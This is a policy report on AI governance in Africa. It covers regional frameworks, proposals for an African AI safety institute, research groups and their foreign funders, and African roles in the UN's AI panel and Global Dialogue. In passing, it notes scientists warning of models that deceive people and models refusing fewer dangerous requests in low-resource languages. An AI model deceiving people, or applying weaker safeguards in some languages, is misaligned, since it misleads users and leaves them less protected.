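Six francophone West African countries have adopted a shared framework for governing AI, which the advocacy organisation Niyel announced in Geneva on 6 July 2026, during the UN's Global Dialogue (Whitehead 2026, *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*). Niyel led the work but cannot make law, so the framework will matter only as far as governments and parliaments write it into their own rules.

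In September, Niyel held a three-day workshop at Senegal's National Assembly for members of parliament from Benin, Burkina Faso and Senegal. allAfrica's *Des parlementaires africains réfléchissent à la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the members and officials from ministries, AUDA-NEPAD and the West African bloc ECOWAS compared the three countries' laws with regional policies. Burkina Faso left ECOWAS in January 2025, so the bloc's rules no longer cover it, but a framework outside ECOWAS can still include it.

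Regional economic communities have stronger legal tools than the AU. ECOWAS, for example, adopted a binding act on data protection in 2010. The East African Community could in principle adopt a similar act for AI, but in November 2026 its ministers had only a draft strategy before them (Whitehead 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*).

The number of overlapping texts is itself becoming a problem. La Francophonie, the organisation of French-speaking countries, has held its first forum on digital governance. *La Francophonie Convenes First Digital Governance Forum* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the forum as part of a "fourth AI rulebook" for francophone Africa. Rwanda belongs to the AU, the East African Community, La Francophonie and Smart Africa. An official in Kigali could spend much of the year at their AI meetings, leaving less time to check the systems that Rwanda's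 clinics use.

The Africa Public Interest AI Council, also new, has a similar name to Smart Africa's council but different concerns. It will advise governments on public participation, local languages, data ownership and risks to democracy, according to Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI's Impact on Democracy in Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on its plans in October 2026, ahead of Kenya's 2027 election. The council could publicise a deepfake campaign or a bad contract, but governments would not have to respond.

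The African School on Internet Governance (AfriSIG) trains people who might later negotiate. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network that campaigns on internet policy, runs it with Research ICT Africa and the Commission's Information Society Division, which also worked on the AI strategy. The school's 14th annual session, held in Accra from 27 October to 1 November 2026, concentrated on AI. APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026* describes a class of judges, members of parliament, regulators, journalists, engineers and activists from at least 13 countries.

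The school has no authority to adopt anything, but it may do more for a common position than some of the councils. One of its aims is to prepare Africans for the UN's dialogue on AI. According to the school's website, AfriSIG, its teachers include Abdul-Hakeem Ajijola, who chairs the AU's cybersecurity expert group and co-wrote the African Digital Compact, which ministers endorsed alongside the AI strategy. A regulator from Malawi can therefore ask someone who drafts AU texts how a clause came about. The school runs for only five and a half days a year, so it cannot replace permanent staff.

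| Body or text | Who runs it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| AU Executive Council | Member governments | Decide the AU's position, but not national AI law |
| Africa AI Council | Smart Africa | Advise |
| Six-country framework | Niyel and six governments | Guide governments, which decide on any laws |
| Africa Public Interest AI Council | Its own members | Advise |
| African School on Internet Governance | APC, Research ICT Africa and the AU Commission | Convene and train |

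### A working group, then a task force

None of these bodies tests AI models. Three proposals would create one that does.

Wiaterek and colleagues want to use the Africa AI Council because national institutions take too long to build. They cite national AI governance plans that run for 12 to 24 months or more. The council could instead immediately bring African experts together in a temporary working group. This group would agree on a regional view of AI risks, advise the council and represent it at international meetings.

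The council would then prescribe a permanent task force. Its experts would make sure that AI models used in Africa met safety standards, and would study how the risks affect particular countries. As governments set up their own safety teams, the task force would gradually become a forum where those teams compared methods. Planning this change is sensible because temporary arrangements often stay in place after other bodies have taken over their work.

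The working group could be cheap and quick, since a dozen experts can write a position paper without an office. But when Wiaterek and colleagues published the proposal in May 2025, it depended on a council that would not have members for another six months. They expected the council to avoid heavy regulation.

They don't name a host for the task force but suggest building on existing centres: Action Lab Africa, the Wits MIND Institute in Johannesburg or the ILINA Program, which Abungu coordinates. A more serious gap is that neither the task force nor the council could order a company to fix a model, and Africa has no common safety standards for models to meet.

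### An institute, language tests and a yearly forum

Segun and colleagues propose a safety institute as one part of a five-part programme. The programme would also create a yearly AU forum and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 languages. They also want governments to teach the public about AI and to base AI policy on human rights, with most attention to the people most likely to suffer economic and social harm.

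The institute would test AI models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and suggest policies. It would also seek enough computing power to run automated evaluations of frontier models. Evaluating frontier models is probably more urgent, because most of the models Africans use come from abroad. Local task teams would handle specific problems, such as campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

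The early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation in real time on social media, messaging services and radio. It might spot a rumour in Oromo that a company's moderators had missed. But a government could use the same system to track its critics. Segun and colleagues do not explain who would run the system, who would decide that a message was false, or whether it could read private messages. The language tests carry much less of this risk, and a testing team could develop them separately.

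The forum would bring together all 55 AU members under the Commission's leadership, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. It would publish a yearly report on AI incidents and risks and draft model regulations. Its most interesting task would be to bargain with technology companies for the whole continent. A company can ignore one small country's request for better safeguards in its main language more easily than a joint request from 55 governments. However, joint bargaining would require the governments to refuse separate deals, and many are competing for the same data centres.

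### An institute run through the AU

Orembo also wants a regional institute, and she is clearer that it would operate through the AU and build on the Continental AI Strategy and the AU's data policy framework. She argues that few African countries could support a sophisticated testing body, so they should pool the experts they have. Civil society groups would have a central role, because they often hear about harm before officials record it.

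Orembo's institute would need to study more than models. To find out whether a welfare system wrongly rejects people, it would need the ministry's records and interviews with claimants. An agreement with an American company could not provide these, but African governments could, for instance by putting a right of inspection into their contracts. They may be reluctant. An AU body answers to the governments whose systems it would examine, and she does not say how it could publish findings that embarrassed one of them.

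### Comparing the designs

| | Wiaterek and colleagues | Segun and colleagues | Orembo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Working group, then task force | Institute and yearly forum | Institute |
| Main work | Agree on a regional view, then check models in use | Test local and frontier models, study risks, advise on policy | Test imported systems in African settings |
| Host | Africa AI Council at first, then open | Open for the institute, AU Commission for the forum | AU, with no department or city named |
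| Staff | Existing experts, number not given | Institute staff and a wider network, number not given | Pooled experts, number not given |
| Cost | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Access to unreleased models | No plan beyond joining international talks | No plan beyond obtaining computing power | No plan, but she notes that access is voluntary |

The lack of a cost estimate makes it hard for a finance minister to approve the institute. A modest version would probably be affordable. As a rough illustration, 15 staff paid an average of $60,000 a year would cost $900,000. Another $1.1 million for computing, travel and translation would bring the annual budget to $2 million, or about $36,000 from each of 55 governments if they split it equally. Such an institute would be tiny next to Britain's, whose forerunner started with £100 million.

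The language tests would cost even less to run. Testing one model in 25 languages would cost about $15,000 if evaluators used as many prompts per language as Akinode and colleagues did, paid graders the same and had three graders assess every answer. Writing and translating the prompts would cost extra, but evaluators could reuse them for later models. Recruiting qualified graders for the smaller languages might be harder than raising the money.

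An African institute could test released models from its first day, but it would need the companies' agreement to test unreleased ones. African governments have some bargaining power as customers, and the AU's strategy puts the continent's population at over 1.46 billion, half of it online. But use of AI is still low in most of Africa, so companies may care more about future sales there than current ones. Publishing careful tests of released models might also persuade a company that the institute's work would be useful to it.

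A regional body could probably join the international network without replacing Kenya, since the European Union is already a member alongside France. The network's members would have to agree, and the AU would have to decide whether the institute's delegate spoke for 55 governments or only for the institute's scientists. The second option would be much easier, because scientists can report that a model fails in Hausa without waiting for a common foreign policy.

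### Whether such an institute exists

No African AI safety institute seems to have opened by early December 2026, and Orembo was still proposing one in July. The closest thing is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town, a university project with no mandate from the AU. It is funded by a multi-year grant with Canadian and British government support, according to its partner, the Global Center on AI Governance.

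The African Union (AU) could designate the Cape Town centre or choose another host. Its members have already agreed to designate a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, and using an existing centre would be faster than founding an institute. The AU Commission could invite applications, pick a host for a fixed term and ask it to begin by testing a few widely used models in a dozen languages. Governments would still argue over the location, and Cape Town's foreign funding might count against it. A network of centres in several regions would reduce that disagreement, but it would also divide an already small number of specialists among more sites.

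## African research groups and who pays for them

An African safety institute would have to hire from a small number of research groups that already share staff and co-write papers, wherever governments put it. Most of these groups rely on money from outside Africa, much of it from the Canadian and British governments. Those funders could influence what African researchers study and what they tell African governments.

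### From training to policy

African researchers usually come to AI safety through a short course or a fellowship. They then write papers with more experienced colleagues, and some go on to advise governments.

The best records of this last step come from Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D). Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in poorer countries, runs the programme with Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). According to FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), a review of the programme's first year in its current form, grantees helped draft the national AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa. They also contributed to the African Union's Continental AI Strategy. FCDO counts 11 new policies or regulations that drew on AI4D evidence that year, which exactly met the target.

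FCDO was reviewing its own programme, and a policy can "draw on" research by citing one report or copying whole clauses. The grantees published only two peer-reviewed articles that year, and 19 working papers and conference papers, so governments were mostly relying on the researchers' reputations and on work that had not been peer-reviewed. The national strategies put growth well ahead of safety, which suggests that involving researchers did not change governments' priorities much.

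### The main groups

The ILINA Program trains African undergraduates and recent graduates through a seminar followed by a research fellowship. In 2024 it invited applicants interested in animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, especially from AI and biology (ILINA Program, 2024). Topics in the *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* included preventing large-scale biological attacks and getting governments in the Global South to worry more about existential risk. The fifth round has a more local emphasis, and *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* invites work that turns evaluation results and data on AI's effects in African countries into advice for African policymakers. ILINA's main safety paper is Ireri and colleagues' paper on severe risks, and five of its nine authors belong to the programme.

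Five of the nine also belong to the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town, and four belong to both. The university launched the Hub with the Global Center on AI Governance on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The Hub has places for 15 honours students (in South Africa, a year of study after a bachelor's degree), four master's students and one doctoral student, according to UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*. It also plans workshops on testing models and a course in AI diplomacy for officials. UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* lists modest targets, including at least six publications, training for at least 20 researchers from seven or more countries, and some influence on policy in at least two African countries.

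The Global Center on AI Governance, the South African think tank behind the Global Index on Responsible AI, has a team of 13. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) records more than 45 publications in the center's second year, as well as certificate courses at three South African universities. The center planned a free online course for 200 people and admitted more than 1,000. It also added questions about AI to a national survey of 3,095 South Africans. About two-thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" refers to, so a government that wants the public's views on AI policy would first have to explain the subject.

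Research ICT Africa, where Orembo wrote her critique of frontier safety testing, approaches AI mainly as a question of justice. Its four 2026 fellows, who each have or are studying for a PhD at a Southern African university, spend three months developing its Just AI Framework of Inquiry (Research ICT Africa, *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows*, 2026).

AI4D's laboratories are spread more widely. In April 2025, FCDO counted 12 at public universities in 11 countries, though those in Nigeria and Ethiopia had not yet opened. Across its programmes, AI4D supported 19 graduate and postgraduate students that year. The laboratories mostly do applied work. For example, the one at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana published pictures of diseased crops and recordings of Ghanaian accents. This is not safety research, but a laboratory that can collect those recordings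 could also use them to test whether a speech system works for Ghanaian speakers. The Cape Town hub is the first AI4D laboratory dedicated to policy and governance, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*.

The most active group in technical training is AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town. It has run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each, and its founder was lead author of a 2025 workshop paper on predicting how AI systems will perform on long tasks. From January to April 2026 it ran a three-month fellowship on cooperative AI, which includes the safety of systems made up of several AI agents. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the ten fellows had mentors from institutions including Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. About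 one applicant in a hundred got a place. Applicants came from all over the world, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many Africans want to do such work.

Masakhane, a research community for African languages, does some of the most practical safety work. Its *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* classes 15 languages as fully ready for safety benchmarks, ten as mostly ready and another 33 as emerging. Kinyarwanda is in the top group, so a lack of basic resources does not explain why the largest new safety tests left it out. Tigrinya is only emerging, so a benchmark limited to the top two groups would miss the main language of Tigray, where people have died after hateful posts on Facebook. The ranking also depends on whether a language is spoken in a country with a national AI policy. This makes some sense for planning, but it could leave people with less protection because their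 government has no such policy.

The Deep Learning Indaba is a yearly general machine-learning meeting that drew over 600 people to Dakar in 2024. It matters for safety mainly as a place to find people who could be trained. Much smaller efforts include a 2026 competition for tools to monitor AI harms or evaluate systems in African settings. The Centre for AI Security and Access offered $10,000 in prizes, according to AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition*.

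### Where the money comes from

AI4D is by far the largest source of funding. It began in 2020 as a partnership between IDRC and Sweden's development agency, according to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*. The British government joined through a deal announced at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the partners later extended the programme to Asia and the Pacific.

A German research funder is paying for a four-year project on African influence over AI rules. The lead researcher works at the University of Bremen, and his partners are the Media Foundation for West Africa in Accra, Media Rights Agenda in Lagos and the Association for Progressive Communications, according to the Volkswagen Foundation's *New 'Change!' Projects Use Research to Shape Change*. The team will survey people in several countries and hold discussions with civil society groups. It will also regularly publish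 analyses of African AI policy documents, according to ZeMKI's *New transdisciplinary project on AI governance in Africa (AI PAN-AFRICANISM)*. The Digital Constitutionalism Network's *Congratulations to DCN Members Redeker, Dinika, Spiniello and EL Qochairi* gives the exact size of the grant.

AI Safety South Africa depends on several smaller funders, according to *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund.

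| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4D, first phase | IDRC and Sweden | CAD 20 million | 2020–2025 |
| AI4D, second phase | FCDO | £53 million | 2024–2029 |
| AI4D, second phase | IDRC | £10.6 million | 2024–2029 |
| Bremen-led consortium | Volkswagen Foundation | €1.87 million | 2026–2030 |
| AI Safety South Africa | UK AI Security Institute | $134,000 | Awarded 2025 |
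| AI Safety South Africa | Open Philanthropy | $117,000 | Not dated |
| Cooperative AI fellowship | Cooperative AI Foundation | $100,000 pledged | 2026 |
| Cooperative AI fellowship | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $30,000 | 2026 |

None of these funders is African. African public universities contribute by hosting laboratories and employing some of the researchers, and the Human Sciences Research Council, a South African state body, collaborated on the South African survey. Nobody seems to have estimated how much these contributions are worth. Safety research is still far from meeting the African Union's goal of relying mainly on African money.

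Most of AI4D's money also goes to work other than safety, such as health tools and farming. The partnership announced at Bletchley was worth CAD 68 million, according to AI4D. Over five years that is about US$10 million a year, roughly five times the cost of a modest African safety institute. Donors could therefore fund such an institute with little new money if they and their grantees preferred it to some current projects.

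Relying on one large donor is risky. Britain provides 83% of the planned budget for AI4D's second phase, but it is cutting foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. FCDO's budget for aid programmes will fall by a third in three years, from £9.3 billion to £6.19 billion, according to Bond (2025), a network of British development organisations. By April 2025, FCDO had paid out about £6.5 million of its £53 million for AI4D, so most of the money could still be cut. The American aid agency USAID had also helped AI4D pay for computing before the US government restructured the agency.

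### Whether the funders set the agenda

The cooperative AI fellowship is the clearest case of a funder choosing the subject. The Cooperative AI Foundation provides its research direction, and the fellowship's stated aims include steering talented people into areas the foundation has identified. An appeal on Manifund describes a "wildcard" track for other subjects, but that track depends on finding other funders. The hopes stated in the appeal include shaping the African AI safety research agenda and informing the Cape Town hub's research. Applicants know these terms in advance, and it is reasonable for a foundation for cooperative AI to fund work in that field. Still, if most technical training in Africa worked this way, foreign foundations would decide which technical problems African researchers learned to solve.

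AI4D leaves more of the choice to its grantees and influences them mainly through what it measures. Its first-year targets covered engagements with senior officials, datasets and health innovations, but not testing AI models. FCDO also worked with IDRC on targets for including women, girls and people with disabilities. Harm to women and girls is now a central focus of the Cape Town hub, which is developing a register of such harms with community organisations as a major current project. This subject fits what the donors want, though the researchers may well have chosen it themselves, since fake sexual images are a serious problem that frontier safety tests rarely cover.

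FCDO's control is more obvious at the top of AI4D, where the highest governing body consists of one senior official from FCDO and one from IDRC. They approve the programme's plans and budgets. IDRC, FCDO, Germany's development ministry and the Gates Foundation make up the wider group of donors that coordinates funding. African researchers advise the programme but have no vote on how it divides the money.

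If donors set the agenda, the work should change when the donors change. Grantees told FCDO that the direction of the work had not changed in any major way after Britain joined, but this is weak evidence because FCDO funds them. The Cape Town hub, AI4D's first laboratory for safety, opened two years after Britain announced its support at a summit on AI safety. That timing is consistent with British influence, but interest in AI safety was growing everywhere then, including among African researchers.

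The two best-known African papers on safety provide some evidence against the criticism. Both have links to the same donors, IDRC and FCDO. These donors fund the Cape Town hub, where five of the authors on the severe-risk paper by Ireri and colleagues work. They also fund the two flagship projects of the think tank that led the white paper by Segun and colleagues. One of the white paper's 25 authors, Matthew Smith, works for IDRC. Yet the white paper takes a broad view of safety that includes surveillance and job losses, while the severe-risk paper concentrates on sudden disasters. If the donors had imposed a position, the two papers would probably be more alike.

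ILINA also raises money from people who care about catastrophic risk, which complicates the comparison. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* asks donors to fund stipends of $12,000 per fellow, in line with other fellowships on existential risk from AI. ILINA was interested in catastrophic risk from the start, so these donors could support it without needing to change its views. This lets ILINA grow faster than groups whose interests no donor shares.

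This kind of selection is hard to detect from published papers. Every researcher can be sincere while the field drifts towards what donors like, and there are no papers to compare on subjects that no donor wants to fund. Lists of rejected proposals would be better evidence, and so would grant agreements that show whether a funder could change a text before publication.

Regardless of who pays them, authors from ILINA, the Global Center on AI Governance and Research ICT Africa have all called for a new regional body to work on AI safety. They may be right, but such a body would probably hire or fund people like them. African funding would not remove this conflict of interest.

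Money from technology companies creates a more direct conflict of interest. The Global Center on AI Governance has worked with Google on training for African data protection authorities and a white paper on cloud policy, and with Meta on aligning AI governance across Africa, the Middle East and Turkey. Google sells cloud services, and the authorities may one day have to investigate either company. The think tank calls itself independent, and its online magazine has a policy against promotional or paid articles, but that policy does not cover its commissioned research. To judge that research, readers would need to know what the companies were allowed to see and change.

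AI4D's measure of success has a similar weakness. The programme judges its effect on policy by how many countries improve their scores on the Global Index on Responsible AI. It also funds the index, and its grantees help write the national strategies that the index assesses. The researchers who collect the evidence may be fair, but an evaluator with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

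Some donor rules are unrelated to research priorities. The Canadian government bars its research funders from supporting people affiliated with certain listed foreign institutions. FCDO discusses this as a possible problem for AI4D in Asia, but the rule could also affect an African researcher with a second post at a listed university.

AI4D also gives multi-year support to some of the bodies that receive the advice, including Niyel, which led the six-country West African framework, and the African Union's AUDA-NEPAD. A minister could therefore hear similar advice from a university, an advocacy group and an African Union agency, and mistake it for three independent opinions, even though the same donors support all three. The shared funding does not make the advice wrong, and without it the minister might have heard only from companies trying to sell their products.

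### How few people there are, and where they go

No one appears to have counted the people who work on AI safety in Africa, but the available numbers are small. The two leading papers have at most 33 different authors, some of whom live outside the continent. The Global Center on AI Governance employs 13 people, who also cover education, labour and human rights. Many more people could help with narrower tasks, as the 307 contributors to the GSMA benchmark showed by writing prompts that make a model fail, but running a testing programme is a different job.

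The shortage limits how quickly more money could help. FCDO worries that a large influx of funds could overwhelm the "relatively small number of institutions" able to manage it. IDRC is considering sending money through larger intermediaries while it helps African institutions strengthen their finances. This could get grants out faster, though the intermediaries would take a share and gain some control. Other donors are trying to increase the supply of researchers. Carnegie Corporation's *African Technology Policy Studies Network* (2025) announces a three-year grant for doctoral and postdoctoral AI training, though the training will take time to produce experienced staff.

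Many of the most successful researchers have posts abroad. Abungu, ILINA's coordinator, is studying for a PhD at Cambridge (LawAI, *Cecil Abungu*). Three of the four people who wrote Masakhane's readiness report also have positions at universities in Germany or Canada. Tegawendé Bissyandé, one of three AI4D researchers on the UN Scientific Panel, founded a laboratory in Burkina Faso and is a professor in Luxembourg. He told AI4D (2026) that it was a privilege to be anchored in both places.

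Some African researchers who work abroad still contribute to research in Africa. A professor in Luxembourg can supervise students in Ouagadougou and may find it easier to get them computing time. This arrangement helps universities more than it helps ministries that need someone on site at short notice to check a supplier's claims.

The training groups also treat jobs abroad as a success. In its fundraising appeal, ILINA mentions its record of helping Africans join top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations. AI Safety South Africa says it has helped at least ten people make major career moves into AI safety, including one who joined BlueDot Impact, a British training organisation, and another who won a place on MATS, a research fellowship based mainly in California. Taking a job abroad is usually a good choice for the individual, since few employers in Africa hire for such work.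 AI Safety South Africa hopes to change that by making Cape Town an international centre for the field, with lower costs than London or San Francisco.

Nobody knows how many trained researchers leave for good. AI4D records how many students it supports, by sex and disability, but its indicators do not cover where they work afterwards. A short yearly survey of former students and fellows would cost very little and show donors whether they were building African institutions or mainly helping talented people emigrate.

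## African members and governments in the UN process and the AI summits

Three of the researchers whom Canada and Britain fund through AI4D sit on the UN Scientific Panel, which writes scientific assessments of AI. Governments discuss the panel's reports each year at the Global Dialogue. Neither body can bind a government or a company, so African members and ministers can have influence there only by supplying evidence or persuading others.

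### How the UN process works

The General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025, following a recommendation by the High-level Advisory Body. Its four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out their rules. No government asked for a vote on it at the time, according to the Assembly's record.

The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, but it does not test models. It publishes a summary report every year and can add short briefs on single topics. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the panel could report that a model refuses fewer dangerous requests in Yoruba than in English, but it could not tell a government to keep that model out of schools.

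The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. In 2026 the co-chairs were the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador. The co-chairs decide what the summary says, so ministers cannot block or add text without their agreement.

Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) compares the Dialogue to the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which sets agendas but makes no rules. The paper predicts that the Dialogue will produce non-binding norms, meaning shared expectations of how states should behave, and possibly some resolutions. An African government could cite these norms when negotiating with a supplier, but could not sue the supplier for ignoring them.

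The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military AI. This excludes the danger of false attack warnings, which the African Union's strategy raises.

### Choosing the panel

UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued an open call for candidates in October 2025, according to the IISD, a Canadian research institute. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated. Guterres wrote in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates. Governments could nominate people, but Guterres chose the 40 names he then proposed. The rules allowed no more than two members from any one country or employer, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest.

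The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026 for three years. Such appointments are normally a formality, but the United States requested a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly voted 117 to two in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

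Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the panel's Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions. The UN's account gives no reason for Tunisia's abstention, so little can be inferred from it. Another 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The account does not name them or the 117 supporters, so it does not show how many African governments backed the panel.

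The American objection did not stop the appointments, but it matters because most of the leading developers are based in the United States. The panel has no power to demand data from them. The panel complains in its own report that even government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

### The eight members from African countries

The UN lists eight of the 40 members under African countries.

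| Member | Country | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | Software engineering and security |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Cabo Verde | Coastal science and geographic data |
| Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | Data visualisation and how people work with AI |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Machine learning for health and development |
| Rita Orji | Nigeria | Human-computer interaction and persuasive technology |
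| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Machine learning for the natural sciences |
| Vukosi Marivate | South Africa | Technology for African languages |
| Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende | Uganda | Applied machine learning |

Africa has eight of the panel's 40 seats, or 20%, which is in line with its share of the world's population, about 19%. It also has 28% of the UN's member states, so it would have 11 seats if they were allocated by number of states. The Western European and Others group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia, is much further from proportional on either measure, with 15 seats but only 15% of the member states and roughly an eighth of the world's people.

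Members' nationalities also don't always match where they work. Orji teaches at Dalhousie University in Canada, and IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN’s new expert panel* counts her as one of two Canadians on the panel. El-Assady works at ETH Zurich and Dieng at Princeton. Tadesse works for Microsoft in Nairobi. Marivate and Nakatumba-Nabende run AI4D laboratories at universities in Pretoria and Kampala, and Bissyandé divides his time between Burkina Faso and Luxembourg.

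The panel's African members all serve in a personal capacity. Marivate does not represent South Africa or take instructions from its government, and he cannot trade his support for a paragraph in return for something the government wants. This weakens him as a negotiator, but he is freer than a diplomat to report that an African government is misusing AI. Bissyandé said after his appointment that he would bring "the realities and aspirations of our communities" to the panel.

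The panel's eight African members have strong expertise in languages, health and how people use AI, but none is known mainly for research on the severe risks that worry ILINA. On those risks, they will probably rely on colleagues such as Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

### What the panel found about the Global South

The panel had less than five months to write its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It came out on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue, and a comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

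Its main argument about poorer countries is that they need computing power, trained people and a government that understands AI, as well as access to it. Without these, a country can use foreign models but has little control over their standards, safeguards or how well they suit local conditions. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and the rest of the world shares 10%.

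The panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because its countries have fewer means of limiting the damage. It adds that safeguards may not match how people commit crimes locally. For instance, an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language, while a safety team abroad would probably test for fake bank emails in English.

The report also states that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in low-resource languages than in English. The language tests published in 2026 support this for cheap models and models anyone can download, but less clearly for the best models. The panel's comprehensive report could usefully treat the two groups separately, because a ministry choosing a model needs to know which group it belongs to.

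The panel cites the UN's trade and development agency for the claim that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. This appears to be an older figure, the Advisory Body's 2024 count of formal membership. When the panel repeated it, most of those countries were about to send delegations to Geneva.

A more serious problem is that the research comes mainly from rich, English-speaking countries, as the panel acknowledges. Economic studies concentrate on large firms and formal jobs. A panel that reviews existing research will inherit these gaps, however many Africans sit on it. Nakatumba-Nabende can point out that nobody has studied how AI affects market traders in Kampala, but the report can't include findings until somebody does.

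The panel has a duty to avoid prescription, but it came close to recommending African safety institutes when it wrote that national and regional institutes "may help" to build capacity. It said the same of sending technical staff to work with regulators. It also suggested that countries might have to pool data, money and computing power because AI development is so expensive. An African official who wanted to fund a regional institute could now cite a UN scientific report in support.

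### What African governments asked for in Geneva

The first Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres said it gave every country "a seat at the table" for the first time (ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026)).

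In the government session on the second afternoon, 11 of the 27 speakers represented African countries. The table summarises their main requests, using an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

| Country | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Chad | Help that takes account of each country's means |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Rules that protect users without shutting out innovation |
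| Malawi | Investment in energy, computing power and skills |
| Mali | National control over data, and African languages in AI |
| Mozambique | Rules that reflect every country's circumstances, and investment in skills and infrastructure |
| Namibia | Open datasets, regional AI hubs and perhaps a fund |
| Rwanda | Matching regulations across Africa, and money for infrastructure and skills |
| Senegal | Money and expertise for an international network on AI training and capacity |
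| Somalia | International cooperation, because no regional bloc can govern AI alone |
| Uganda | Partnerships on computing power, training and finance |
| Zimbabwe | A global fund, and mutual recognition of AI ethics standards |

Money, skills and infrastructure dominate the list, as they do in the governments' own AI strategies. None of the 11 asked for access to unreleased models or for help setting up a testing institute, although the panel had raised the idea of regional institutes days before. In the same session, Germany's minister announced that his country would create an institute to evaluate advanced AI systems.

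Malawi's minister, Shadreck Namalomba, came closest to explaining why. He said Malawi lacked the scale of richer countries but had to meet the same standards, which left it to "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind". On his account, safety requires electricity, experts and computers that Malawi does not have. This is a fair description of testing frontier models, but it is less convincing for cheaper measures, such as asking a supplier for its test results in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language.

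Namibia's minister, Emma Theofelus, warned that AI bias and online abuse were threatening the gains Namibian women had made, including in politics. Mali's minister, who represented a military government, asked for a sovereign right to collect and analyse national data. Such a right could protect Malians from foreign companies, but not from their own government.

In the separate session on safety, South Africa's delegate demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. Orembo noted that the organisers had framed the session around making national rules compatible, so delegates spent little time on what safety means. Scientists warned of models that deceive people, while most speakers from the Global South talked about power and capacity. Orembo thinks aligning rules before agreeing on a definition of safety could spread the same blind spots everywhere.

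The United States took part despite its objection in February. Its representative, Katie Strickland, argued that only voluntary cooperation between government and industry was agile enough to keep up with AI security. She also offered to spread American AI technology through partnerships with individual countries. Five days earlier, Research ICT Africa had warned African governments that separate deals with powerful countries weaken their common position. However, a government that is offered a data centre may see little reason to wait for the other 53 African governments.

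The session ended before every delegation on the list had spoken. Organisations outside government were even less certain to be heard. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a side event that week complained that nobody could see how their contributions shaped the results. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, which consulted researchers, officials and companies on a written submission, had asked the UN to publish whose input influenced its decisions. The UN received about 1,500 written submissions, so without such a record it would be very hard to tell whether any particular one had an influence.

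### What happened to the request for a fund

African governments' request for money is the easiest of their requests to trace to a UN text. In April 2025, the Kigali summit's declaration proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. Rwanda's minister told the Geneva meeting that 49 African countries had adopted the declaration.

Guterres proposed a smaller, worldwide fund in a report on voluntary ways to pay for AI training and infrastructure, and he promoted it at the New Delhi summit in February (Guterres, 2026). His target was $3 billion. The African Observatory then asked for a fund dedicated to computing power in the Global South, with fragile states as a priority.

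In Geneva, Zimbabwe supported Guterres's fund by name, Senegal welcomed the report that proposed it, and Namibia suggested "maybe even" a fund for developing states. The G77, the largest bloc of developing countries, was more cautious. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) asked governments to put "innovative voluntary financing options" into operation, without insisting on a fund. The Scientific Panel wrote that a fund may help.

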